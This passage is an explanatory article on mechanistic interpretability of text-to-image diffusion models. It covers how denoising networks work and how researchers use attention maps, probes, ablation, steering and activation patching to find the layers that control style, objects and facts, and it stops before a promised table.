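# Mechanistic interpretability of image diffusion models: finding the internal features that cause what is generated

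## What happens inside a diffusion model when it makes an image?

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and using a single neural network to remove the noise step by step. Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1, two widely used families of programs that turn a written prompt into an image, both work this way. Engineers choose how the network learns, but nobody writes down what it learns, so there is no record of where it represents a cat, a shade of red or Van Gogh's style. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. For image generators, that means finding which internal parts cause which contents of the picture.

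### Learning to remove noise

The training task is simple to state. Take a real image x₀, add random noise ε to it, and have the network work out what noise went in. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, write the mixture as

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where the timestep t sets how much noise there is, and ᾱₜ is a constant that shrinks from about 1 towards 0 as t grows. At ᾱₜ = 0.99 the picture looks slightly grainy. At ᾱₜ = 0.01 the picture has a weight of 0.1 against almost 1 for the noise, and a human eye would find little but static. The network receives xₜ, t and, in a text-to-image model, an encoding c of the caption. It returns a prediction ε̂ of the noise. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error

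L = ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖²

averaged over images, noise levels and random draws of noise.

Learning to predict noise can teach a network about cats because a noisy image does not settle which part of it is noise. To guess well, the network has to know what images usually look like. At high noise levels, the input holds almost no trace of the picture, so the guess has to rest on the caption and on regularities in the training images.

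The model's noise prediction also gives an estimate of the finished picture. Rearranging the first formula gives x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ, and researchers can turn this estimate into a viewable image at any step. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) does this partway through 28-step runs of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In its examples from step 6, the details under study are still blurred or missing.

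Newer models use a slightly different method, rectified flow. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) mix picture and noise along a straight line, zₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε, and train the network to predict the velocity ε − x₀, which points from the picture to the noise. FLUX.1 does the same. The paper also shows how to convert between the old and new prediction targets, so the change matters little for interpretability. At every step, the network still outputs a direction in which to move the whole noisy image.

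### From static to picture

To generate an image, a program starts with pure random noise. It runs a network that predicts the noise, subtracts part of that prediction, and feeds the slightly cleaner result back into the same network. Each pass through this denoising network is one denoising step, and the image is noisiest in the early steps. The same prompt with different starting noise gives a different picture. If the prompt and starting noise are both the same and the sampler adds no fresh randomness, the same picture comes out again. Experimenters therefore hold the prompt and noise fixed and change one thing inside the network, so that any difference in the image is due to that change.

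Most of these models denoise a small grid of numbers, called the latent image, instead of pixels. An autoencoder, a separate network trained beforehand, compresses pictures into this form. In Peebles and Xie's models, a 256 × 256 image with three colour channels becomes a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers at each position, which is 48 times fewer numbers. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced this design, which Stable Diffusion uses, in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* to save computation. Producing 50,000 samples with a pixel-based model took about five days on one graphics processor, and they argued that most of the bits in an image encode detail that nobody perceives. After the last denoising step, the autoencoder's decoder turns the grid back into pixels. The latent image keeps the picture's layout, so its top left corner becomes the top left corner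 of the picture.

Sampling is still slow because it runs a large network many times. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number for a flow model at 50 to 250 evaluations per image. Few-step models need between one and four. *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (Sauer, Lorenz and colleagues, 2023) describes the training method behind one of them, SDXL Turbo. A copy of a trained many-step model, called the student, learns from two training signals to clean a noisy image in a single pass. The first comes from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the student's images from real ones, while the student learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real. The second comes from the original many-step model, called the teacher. The teacher denoises the student's image after fresh noise is added, and the student learns to match the result.

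The copying is essential. When Sauer and colleagues started a student from random weights, its FID was 293.6 instead of 20.6 (FID measures the distance between generated and real images, and lower is better). This suggests that a few-step model mostly reworks the mechanisms it copied. FLUX.1[schnell], a model with 12 billion parameters, also needs only one to four steps, which its maker, Black Forest Labs, credits to a related distillation method. Such models are convenient for interpretability because, when run in one step, they generate an image in a single pass through the network.

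### One prompt on its way through the network

Suppose the prompt is "a red cube on a wooden table". A text encoder, usually a pretrained one, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and its context. Stable Diffusion uses the text half of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes this encoder as a stack of 12 blocks. The encoder's output goes to the denoising network at every step.

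In Stable Diffusion and SDXL Turbo the denoising network is a U-Net. The first part of a U-Net shrinks the latent image to a coarser grid, a bottleneck processes the coarse version, and the last part expands it again. Basu and colleagues count 70 layers of three types in Stable Diffusion's U-Net. Residual layers use convolutions, which update each position from its neighbours. The other two types use attention, the operation

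Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

In cross-attention, each image position has a query (a row of Q), and each prompt token has a key and a value (rows of K and V). The dot product of a query and a key measures how well they match, d is the number of entries in each of those vectors, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The position then receives the weighted sum of the values. Where the cube is forming, the weights might be largest for "red" and "cube". Self-attention is the same operation, but the queries, keys and values all come from the image, so information can pass between its regions. An attention layer runs several of these operations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own learned matrices.

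The layers do not overwrite one another's work. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, write the effect of one of SDXL Turbo's 11 cross-attention transformer blocks (each a stack of attention and other layers) as

D_out = D_in + T(D_in, c)

where D is the residual stream, the running sum that passes through the network, and T is whatever the block computes from it and from the encoded prompt c. Because the contribution arrives by addition, a researcher can record it by itself, take it out, or put another in its place.

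Peebles and Xie replaced the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, or DiT. It cuts the latent image into small patches, turns each patch into a token and passes the tokens through a stack of identical blocks, with no shrinking and expanding. A 32 × 32 latent image in patches of 2 × 2 gives 256 tokens. The model receives the timestep through scaling and shifting factors applied equally to every token. A DiT has no convolutions to tie a patch to its neighbours and, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) points out, has to learn all spatial structure from data. Peebles and Xie's version took a class label such as "malamute" instead of a prompt.

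Esser and colleagues added text with the multimodal diffusion transformer (MM-DiT), the design that most current open models share. Text tokens and image tokens travel in two streams with separate weights. In each block, joint attention combines both sets of tokens into one sequence, runs a single attention operation over it, and splits the result again. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) stresses that information flows both ways, since every text token attends to every image token and vice versa. A U-Net uses the same encoding of the prompt throughout, whereas the text tokens in an MM-DiT change from block to block and take in information about the image. This makes it much harder to separate the representation of the prompt from that of the image.

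According to *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), FLUX.1 has 19 of these two-stream blocks, followed by 38 single-stream blocks that process text and image tokens together with shared weights. For a 512 × 512 picture, it uses 1,024 image tokens, each covering 16 × 16 pixels, and 512 text positions. At the end, the model discards the text tokens and decodes only the image tokens. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has 24 blocks, all two-stream.

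### Guidance

Many-step models usually exaggerate the effect of the prompt, by a method from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they deleted the label at random from some examples, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without it. At every denoising step the sampler runs the network twice and combines the two predictions:

ε̂_guided = ε̂(xₜ, t, ∅) + s · [ε̂(xₜ, t, c) − ε̂(xₜ, t, ∅)]

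Here ∅ is the empty prompt and s is the guidance scale. With s = 1, the formula returns the ordinary prompted prediction. If the unprompted run predicts 0.3 for some number in the latent image and the prompted run predicts 0.5, then s = 5 gives 1.3, far above both. Ho and Salimans, who write the scale as w = s − 1, found that stronger guidance increases fidelity but reduces variety.

Guidance produces two sets of activations (the numbers a layer produces for a given input) at each step instead of one, and an intervention has to account for both. Surkov and colleagues found that adding the same feature in both runs makes the effects inhibit each other. This is expected because the guidance formula subtracts one run's output from the other's. They therefore add the feature in the prompted run and subtract it in the unprompted one. SDXL Turbo does not use guidance by default, so it avoids this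 problem.

### Neurons, features and circuits

The smallest part one could study is a neuron, a single unit in a layer whose activation is one number. Each of the SDXL Turbo blocks that Surkov and colleagues analysed contains 51,200 neurons. Besides being numerous, neurons make poor units of explanation because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron might respond to car wheels, handwriting and snow. A common explanation is that a network has to represent more properties than it has neurons, so it spreads each property over many neurons.

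Researchers instead look for features, a term with no single agreed definition. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several things it may refer to, including a neuron, a direction and a component of a circuit, while *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) reserves it for units that do not break down into simpler factors. In work on diffusion models, it mostly means a direction in activation space that represents one recognisable property. If a is the list of activations at one position and v is the direction for "fur", then vᵀa measures how much fur the network represents there. Researchers usually find these directions with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few such directions.

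A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. In an invented example, a text token carries a feature for "red", an attention head moves that feature to the patches where the cube is forming, and a later feature gives those patches their colour. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to the "Circuits" programme of 2020, which grew out of work on networks that recognise images. The idea then spread to language models. Researchers developed most of today's tools there and have since applied them to image models.

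### What changes when the output is a picture

Interpretability tools built for language models do not fit diffusion models perfectly, because a diffusion model uses the same weights to revise the entire picture at every step. A language model also runs the same network repeatedly, but each run adds a word and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. A diffusion model's inputs range from static to a nearly finished image, and Mazur and colleagues note that the distribution of inputs to a given layer shifts along the way. A part of the network may therefore have one function at the second step and another at the twentieth. Later steps can also undo or amplify an earlier change, so an experimenter has to choose when to intervene as well as where.

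"Where" can also mean a place in the picture, since positions in a diffusion model correspond to parts of the image rather than places in a sentence, as they do in a language model. Yamamoto and colleagues write that each patch token translates directly into a visual element of the final image. Surkov and colleagues could record a feature in SDXL Turbo as a 16 × 16 map of where in the picture it is active, and could add the feature to a single region.

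The effect of an intervention is harder to measure in a diffusion model than in a language model. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next word, so disabling an attention head can show up directly as a drop in the probability of "Paris". A diffusion model outputs an image with no such probability for "cat", so a person or another model has to judge what the image shows. Basu and colleagues used the CLIP score, an automatic measure of how well an image matches a text. Others use human raters, or models that answer questions about images. All of these make mistakes, and they are of little use for things the generator gets wrong even without intervention. Basu and colleagues excluded viewpoint and the number of objects for that reason.

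### Which models researchers can open

All of this requires access to the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) reports no closed language model that provides its internal states, whereas open-weight models give full access to them, which is enough for many but not all interpretability questions. Image generators divide the same way. Stable Diffusion, SDXL Turbo, FLUX.1[schnell] and Stable Diffusion 3.5 can be downloaded, and nearly everything known about how image generators work inside comes from studying them and a few related models.

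Outsiders can study the commercial systems only through their outputs, and with some of them they do not even control the input. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026), a comparison of eight generators, found that GPT-Image-1.5, Nano Banana and Ideogram v3 rewrite the prompt before they draw, and that only Ideogram returns the rewritten text. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), classifiers trained on images from GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, Nano Banana 2.1, Grok Imagine Image 2.0 and Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro could tell from texture which system had made a picture, but the images do not show which internal part produces that texture. Batifol and colleagues describe OpenAI's and Google's generators as embedded in multimodal language models, so their internal design may differ from that of FLUX.1 in ways that matter, though nobody outside the companies can check.

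## How can one tell that an internal part causes what appears in the image?

A researcher with a model's weights can record its activations while it generates an image of a monkey in a hat, and some will be high exactly where the hat appears. These activations may cause the hat, or they may only respond to a hat produced by another part of the network. To find out which, the researcher has to change the activations and see whether the hat changes. In early studies of image generators, researchers recorded activations, and only gradually did they begin to run experiments that changed them.

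### Attention maps

Cross-attention was the obvious place to start because it gives every prompt token a weight at each image position, so the weights for any word can be drawn as a map. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) enlarged these maps in Stable Diffusion 2.0 to the size of the image and summed them over all heads, layers and denoising steps. This produces one heat map for each word in a prompt such as "monkey with hat walking".

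To check the maps, they took 200 generated images and outlined by hand the objects named in the prompts. They compared each outline with the pixels where the word's heat was at least 40% of its maximum. The overlap (shared area divided by combined area) averaged 58% to 65%, against about 20% for marking the whole image. Human raters scored the maps for verbs and adjectives as close to "good".

Attention maps are decent at locating things, but they may not locate causes, because a head's output depends on both the attention weight and the value vector it multiplies. A head can give "hat" a weight of 0.9 and still write almost nothing into the residual stream if that vector is close to zero. For this reason, Bae, Jo and colleagues study what the heads write in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026)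 still uses the maps, but only as a "useful attribution signal".

Tang and colleagues considered testing by perturbation but decided against it because even minor perturbations gave significantly different images in their pilot experiments. This is a problem for any intervention on a diffusion model. If every small change alters the whole image, then a change to a hat in the image is weak evidence that the altered part controls the hat.

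Maliha and Hougen (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, supplement cross-attention maps with an experiment. They delete one word from the prompt and generate the image again with the same random seed. If deleting "hat" removes the hat and leaves the rest of the image unchanged, the word caused the hat. They also give each attention head a "spike score", which measures how far its distribution over the words shifts between the two runs.

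This shows which words cause the change in the picture, but not which heads do, because deleting a word changes the input to the whole network. A head with a high spike score may produce the change or merely react to it. Some reaction is unavoidable. Attention weights add up to 1, so a head that attended to "hat" has to spread that weight over other tokens once the word is gone.

### Probes

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a property of an image from the network's activations. If it succeeds on new images, the activations contain information about the property.

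Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram, in *Revelio* (2025), trained lightweight classifiers and sparse autoencoders on several layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. For photographs of cats and dogs, the bottleneck grouped animals that were in similar positions against the background. Breeds were easiest to distinguish at a block in the expanding half of the U-Net. Accuracy dropped sharply at the next block, where features followed textures such as grass. For more varied objects, such as sailing ships and elephants, the bottleneck's features matched the categories best, probably because coarse shape is enough to separate them. The most informative layer therefore depends on which categories are being distinguished. These results do not establish that the network uses breed information to draw a Samoyed, because the inputs were existing photographs, fed in with an empty prompt.

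In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) used probes and then interventions to test whether Stable Diffusion v1 represents the depth of the scene it is drawing, even though it learned from flat images without depth information. They generated 1,000 images in 15 steps each and kept the 617 that were suitable. Two existing vision models labelled which pixels belonged to the main object and how near each pixel was. Chen and colleagues then trained linear probes on the outputs of the self-attention layers, one for each layer and step.

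At the last step, the object probes reached an average Dice coefficient of 0.85 (twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, where 1 is a perfect match), and the depth probes had an average error of 0.47. Activations have so many entries that a probe can find spurious patterns in them, so Chen and colleagues also trained probes on a network with random weights. The best of those had a Dice coefficient of 0.30 for objects and an error of 0.95 for depth. The trained network has therefore learned to represent this information, but Chen and colleagues state that this does not imply the representation has a causal role.

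So they changed the representation. They shifted the object's outline by 90 to 120 pixels in each direction, then used gradient descent to adjust the activations so that the frozen probe would output the shifted outline. They adjusted the self-attention layers in the U-Net's expanding half during the first five steps, keeping the prompt, starting noise and weights the same. Over 1,855 such runs, the object in the new picture matched the shifted outline with a median Dice coefficient of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original pictures. When they shifted the depth map in the same way, the median error was 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the original pictures.

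This is good causal evidence, because the objects moved to places that the experimenters had chosen in advance, which random damage would be unlikely to do. However, the baseline is no intervention, and an equally large change in a random direction would be more informative. The vision models that supplied the probes' training labels also scored the results, so a systematic error in those models would affect both the labels and the scores.

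Yamamoto and colleagues used the same approach in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a much more flexible probe. They trained a language model to answer questions such as "What color is the capital letter A?" from the generator's activations. Its accuracy was consistently low when they withheld the activations or shuffled them between questions, so the answers depended on the particular image. They then trained a small addition to the generator's weights to push the language model's answer towards a chosen attribute.

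A comparison of this method with other ways of steering limited how much each could change the picture. Under the tightest limit, the method produced the attribute 41% of the time, against 17% for Concept Sliders, an existing method. Under the loosest limit, the figures were 81% and 76%. Most of the advantage disappears when larger changes are allowed, and a comparison that ignored the size of the change would not have shown this.

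### Directions in the bottleneck

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, intervened without a probe. They edited pictures of faces, dogs, churches and bedrooms by adding a vector Δh to h, the activation at the U-Net's bottleneck. For example, one vector might add a smile. They report that a vector has the same effect on different images and works consistently across timesteps, that scaling it scales the effect, and that the edits preserve image quality.

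Their method has a peculiarity, the asymmetric reverse process. A denoising step first estimates the finished picture and then puts back some of the predicted noise to prepare for the next step. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) writes the sampler as

xₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · P(ε̂ with h + Δh) + D(ε̂ with h)

where P is the estimate of the finished picture and D is the part that restores noise. Only P receives the shifted bottleneck.

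If Δh shifts both P and D, the two changes partly cancel. Suppose Δh changes the noise prediction by δ. In a deterministic sampler, P's term then changes by −√ᾱₜ₋₁ · √(1 − ᾱₜ) / √ᾱₜ · δ, and D would change by +√(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) · δ if it were shifted too. With ᾱₜ = 0.5 and ᾱₜ₋₁ = 0.6, these changes are −0.77δ and +0.63δ. Shifting both leaves −0.14δ, while shifting only P gives a change more than five times as large. This fits a later finding in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) that edits also work without the asymmetry, which only amplifies them.

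The same paper points out that the bottleneck does not completely specify the image. The method also does not work on diffusion transformers, which have no bottleneck. Researchers still use it on models that have one. For example, *FLUID* (2025) uses bottleneck directions to replace the identity of faces in photographs.

### Ablation, steering and patching

Most experiments on a network's internal parts use one of three interventions. In ablation, researchers remove a part's contribution and look at what goes missing. Surkov and colleagues left out SDXL Turbo's cross-attention blocks one at a time. Leaving out one block changed the composition, including the size and orientation of objects, and leaving out another removed most of the colour and texture.

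An experimenter can remove a part's contribution by replacing its activation with zeros or with its average over many inputs. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide based on language models, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for the network. Both replacements can produce off-distribution activations, which are unlike those the network normally produces. The image may then lose coherence because the next layer receives an unusual input, even if the removed part had little to do with the image's content.

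Steering, as in the bottleneck edits, adds a multiple of a direction v to an activation h, giving h′ = h + αv. A positive α strengthens the property associated with v, and a negative α weakens it.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. For example, a clean run uses the prompt "a red cube on a wooden table", and a corrupted run uses "a blue cube on a wooden table" with the same starting noise. The experimenter saves the output of one layer in the clean run, then repeats the corrupted run with the saved output in place of that layer's own. This third run is called the restored run. In the invented numbers below, redness is the share of the cube's pixels that are red, and the last row shows a patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean run.

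| Run | Prompt | Layer output comes from | Redness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | red cube | its own run | 0.90 |
| Corrupted | blue cube | its own run | 0.10 |
| Restored | blue cube | clean run | 0.70 |
| Reverse patch | red cube | corrupted run | 0.86 |

The usual score is the share of the lost effect that the patch brings back:

(restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (0.70 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.75

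*On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) uses this ratio for language models given damaged images. It also includes a sensible check of the set-up. Replacing the output of a whole block should restore the clean result exactly, and it did.

Patching is more selective than ablation because everything the two prompts share stays the same. The parts that draw the table do much the same thing in both runs, so patching them has little effect. Ablating them would spoil the picture, which might make them look important for colour.

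### Necessary, sufficient and specific

In the example, the layer's clean output is largely sufficient for a red cube, since it restores 75% of the redness. But it is hardly necessary, because when the reverse patch removes the layer's red information from the clean run, redness falls only from 0.90 to 0.86, or 5% of the gap. Some other part must be able to supply the colour.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain such results with logic gates. Suppose the cube turns red if layer A or layer B carries "red". Restoring either is then enough, but corrupting either does nothing, because the other one still works. Now suppose that the cube turns red only if A and B both carry it. Corrupting either one destroys the effect, and restoring either one alone achieves nothing. An experimenter who patches in only one direction will miss parts of one of these circuits. (Heimersheim and Nanda call patching from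 clean to corrupted "denoising", which has nothing to do with removing noise from an image.)

In language models, backup parts can take over when another part is disabled. In one study, the backup compensated for about 70% of the disabled part's contribution, so ablation revealed only the remaining 30%. In a diffusion model, later steps can also redraw what an intervention spoiled in an earlier one.

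An intervention is specific if it changes the intended property and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. This is difficult to achieve in image models, where activations cover the whole picture. *ActErase* (2026) notes that patching entire feature maps often degrades the image by disrupting unrelated content. It uses a mask to patch only the activations that differ between two prompts.

A feature can also respond selectively to something without having the expected effect on the image. Surkov and colleagues examined the nine most active features of one SDXL Turbo block on a prompt about a sloth at a barbecue party. Six changed the image as expected when strengthened or weakened, including features for collars and suit buttons. The other three did not, although one responded clearly to pavilions.

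### Measuring the change

Redness is easy to define. For most properties, the choice of measure is harder and can decide the result.

The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches a text. It rises when a bunny becomes more like "a cute little pig with big eyes", but it may also rise when the bunny is replaced by a pig in a completely different scene. Researchers therefore pair it with a measure of how much the picture has changed. One such measure, LPIPS, passes two pictures through an image network and computes the distance between their activations. Surkov and colleagues copied features from a run that generated the pig into one that generated the bunny, and plotted CLIP similarity to the pig prompt against LPIPS distance from the original bunny. A good intervention greatly increases similarity while changing the picture little. *DreamReader* (2026), a toolkit for studying text-to-image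 models, lists both measures along with FID, but FID compares whole collections of images and is of little use for a single edit.

LPIPS does not distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones. Segmentation masks help because they outline the object, so an experimenter can measure changes inside and outside it separately. However, the masks need checking. Surkov and colleagues examined the first 50 examples in each of nine editing categories and kept only those where the pictures contained what the prompts asked for and the masks selected it correctly, which left between 20 and 47 examples per category.

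A vision-language model can judge properties that no formula captures, such as whether a dog is sitting. Yamamoto and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to check answers against the finished images. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate how fine-grained their features were, but found the ratings noisy and very sensitive to the instructions. They based their conclusions mainly on class labels instead.

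Human raters can check all of these measures, provided that they see edited and unedited pictures in shuffled order without knowing which is which. A rater who knows that a cube is supposed to have become redder is likely to see more red. Human labels are slow to collect, so they work best for testing an automatic measure on a sample of pictures.

Heimersheim and Nanda add two warnings about language models that also apply to image models. First, a yes-or-no measure attributes the whole effect to whichever part pushes the result over the threshold. If redness rises from 0.1 to 0.4, a judge asked "Is the cube red?" may answer no both times. Second, a difference between two scores can improve merely because a patch damages the image. For example, redness minus blueness might be 0.8 in the clean run and −0.8 in the corrupted one. A patch that turns the cube grey brings this score to 0, which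 counts as restoring half the effect.

### How guidance multiplies an intervention

Classifier-free guidance makes the strength of an intervention hard to state, because each denoising step combines two predictions, one made with the prompt (c) and one made without it (u). The guided prediction is c + a(c − u), where a is the guidance scale minus 1. If a = 7, adding d to c alone shifts the guided prediction by 8d, while adding d to both predictions shifts it by d.

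Suppose an intervention shifts the prediction of any pass it is applied to by δ. This is a linear approximation, since in reality the same change to an activation can have different effects in the two passes. Adding the intervention to both passes gives

(c + δ) + 7[(c + δ) − (u + δ)] = c + 7(c − u) + δ

so the shift counts once. If the experimenter adds it to the prompted pass only, it counts 1 + 7 = 8 times. If the experimenter adds it there and subtracts it from the unprompted pass, it counts 1 + 7 + 7 = 15 times.

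Surkov and colleagues tried all three methods in SDXL with a feature for tiger texture. Adding it to both passes had no visible effect, even at double strength. Adding it to the prompted pass alone worked, and adding it there while subtracting it from the other pass worked best. The calculation predicts this order, with shifts of 2δ, 8δ and 15δ. The last method may therefore have looked best only because its shift was the largest. A fair comparison would almost double the strength in the prompted-only case.

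The same arithmetic applies to ablation. If a part contributes δ to both passes, removing it from both changes the result by δ. If it contributes δ only to the pass with the prompt, removing it changes the result by 8δ. Ablation under guidance therefore exaggerates the importance of parts that respond to the prompt relative to parts the model needs for any picture.

### What patching can and cannot establish

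A patching result concerns only the difference between two prompts. Swapping red for blue can locate the parts that handle a cube's colour but not the parts that make it a cube, and the result may not hold for cars. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) considers evidence for a circuit strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. It also recommends patching unrelated activations as a control.

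Even careful patching can mislead if the experimenter changes one place at a time. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) ask what happens when someone measures the effect of one part and assumes that effect stays the same after another part has changed. Suppose part A outputs a number a, and part B receives it and outputs a copy, b. In the clean run, both are 0. Patching A changes b to match a, while patching B leaves a at 0. The experimenter therefore sees only cases where b = a or a = 0.

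Two possible mechanisms for the output are y = a + b and y = a + b + a(b − a). The extra term is 0 whenever b = a or a = 0, so the two mechanisms give the same output under any single patch. Changing both parts at once, to a = 1 and b = 2, gives 3 under the first mechanism and 4 under the second.

The problem grows with the number of parts. For two parts in such a linear chain, a general cubic formula has 10 coefficients. Single patches can determine only 7 independent combinations of them, which leaves 30% undetermined. With five parts, 71.4% is undetermined.

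In real networks, single patches gave at least some information about every cubic mechanism in all 185 runs that Kadu and colleagues analysed, but the evidence was often weak. In 171 of the runs, the interaction that single patches detect worst was over ten times more visible (in mean square) when both parts changed together.

They also propose a direct test. Let Y(u, v) be the output when part A takes the replacement value u and part B takes v, with 0 standing for the clean value. The contrast

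Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

is zero if B's effect is the same whether or not A has changed. For a well-known circuit in the language model GPT-2 small, the contrast was only 2.62% of the typical effect in the median run. Single measurements in that circuit therefore seem to carry over well on average, although the largest deviation within a run was typically 17.4%. Kadu and colleagues treat the result as exploratory because their comparison with unrelated attention heads was inconclusive.

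They tested only language models, but the same worry applies even more to diffusion models. A diffusion model's output at one step is its input at the next, so a single layer in a 28-step run acts as 28 linked parts. A researcher who finds that a layer matters at step 4 and at step 5 cannot simply add the two effects. The four-point test would need four pictures from the same starting noise: one unchanged, two with one patch each while the other activation stays at its clean value, and one with both patches.

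## Which layers and attention heads control style, objects and facts?

Activation patching can, in principle, find the parts of an image generator that produce a given style or object. In 2023, Basu and colleagues tried this on every layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4, for objects, styles, colours and actions. Other researchers have since searched newer models, individual attention heads and diffusion transformers. Their results often differ, largely because they measured different effects.

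### Tracing a name through Stable Diffusion

The 2023 method, causal tracing, is a form of patching in which the corrupted run has a damaged prompt instead of a different one. With a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", Basu and colleagues added random noise to the vectors for the artist's name, and the style disappeared from the picture. They then restored one layer at a time from the clean run, at every denoising step. They counted a layer as causal if the CLIP score between the new picture and the original caption was high enough. To set the threshold, they had people judge whether the restored pictures matched their captions, for ten prompts per attribute.

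The U-Net had causal layers in many places, most densely in the expanding half. The first self-attention layer could restore style but not objects, colours or actions. Most of the other causal layers were self-attention or residual layers. Cross-attention, through which the prompt enters the U-Net, hardly seemed to matter, apart from one layer at the bottleneck that restored actions.

In a more drastic test, they restored one residual layer and replaced the whole encoded caption with noise in every later cross-attention layer. The object in the caption still appeared. A residual layer passes on its input along with what it adds, so copying its output also restores much of what earlier layers had computed. A high score for such a layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer itself holds the knowledge.

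In the text encoder, by contrast, only one layer was causal, and it was the same one for all four attributes. This was the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the subject's name. Each token in CLIP's text encoder can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens, so the last token of "Van Gogh" is the first that can combine the whole name. Earlier causal tracing studies of language models such as GPT-J had located facts in the middle layers' MLPs (small networks that process each token separately). The results may differ because a language model has to supply a missing fact, whereas CLIP only has to describe the prompt to a U-Net that has learned what a Van Gogh looks like.

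A single site is convenient because one can edit it without any training. The 2023 editing method, DiffQuickFix, changes only the output matrix W of that attention layer. Let kᵢ be the vector that the matrix receives for the unwanted name in caption i, and vᵢ the vector that the original matrix W′ produces for a neutral replacement. The edit chooses W to minimise

Σ ‖W·kᵢ − vᵢ‖² + λ‖W − W′‖²

The first term makes the name produce the replacement's output, and the second keeps W close to the original. This problem has an exact solution:

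W = (λW′ + Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)(λI + Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ)⁻¹

As an invented example with single numbers, suppose W′ = 2, k = 1, v = 0.5 and λ = 0.1. Then W = (0.2 + 0.5) / 1.1 ≈ 0.64, so the name now produces 0.64, close to the target of 0.5, instead of 2.

The edit takes less than a second, about a thousandth of the time needed to retrain the U-Net. When Basu and colleagues removed 50 artists' styles at once, the average CLIP score between the pictures and the artists' names fell from 0.29 to 0.21. They also updated facts, meaning whom the model draws for a role such as "President of the United States". The score for Donald Trump fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score for Joe Biden rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The same kind of edit failed in each of the encoder's other 11 self-attention layers, so in this case the layer identified by tracing was the right one to edit.

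However, the edit changes what a name refers to, and the U-Net can still draw the original object or style. After an edit replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, the tower still appeared in pictures of Paris. Similarly, after an edit removed Van Gogh's style, the prompt "Starry Night painting" still produced it, even though the prompt doesn't contain his name.

### Feeding a second prompt to a few layers

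The single site appears only in some models. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found it again in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in SDXL, which combines two CLIP-type encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses a T5 encoder (a language model trained on text alone). From this handful of models, they concluded that the site arises only when a model uses a CLIP encoder by itself. They also traced the U-Nets but did not find a good alternative. Only about 5% of the layers in SDXL were causal, and DeepFloyd had no strongly causal layers.

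They therefore devised a different experiment, LocoGen. It gives a few adjacent cross-attention layers a second prompt, such as "a house in the style of a painting", while the others still receive the one that names Van Gogh. If the style disappears, those few layers control it. The search works as follows:

1. Choose a group size m, and collect pairs of prompts that differ only in the attribute.
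2. For every group of m adjacent cross-attention layers, generate pictures with the second prompt in that group and the original prompt everywhere else.
3. For styles and objects, compute the average CLIP score with the original prompt and pick the group with the lowest. For facts, the second prompt contains the correct answer, so compute the score with that prompt and pick the group with the highest.
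4. Try different values of m, and keep the smallest whose best group passes a fixed threshold.

Restricting the search to adjacent layers makes it feasible. SDXL has 70 cross-attention layers, which form 12,103,014 possible groups of five, but only 66 of those groups consist of adjacent layers. The table gives the first layer of the group that LocoGen found for each attribute.

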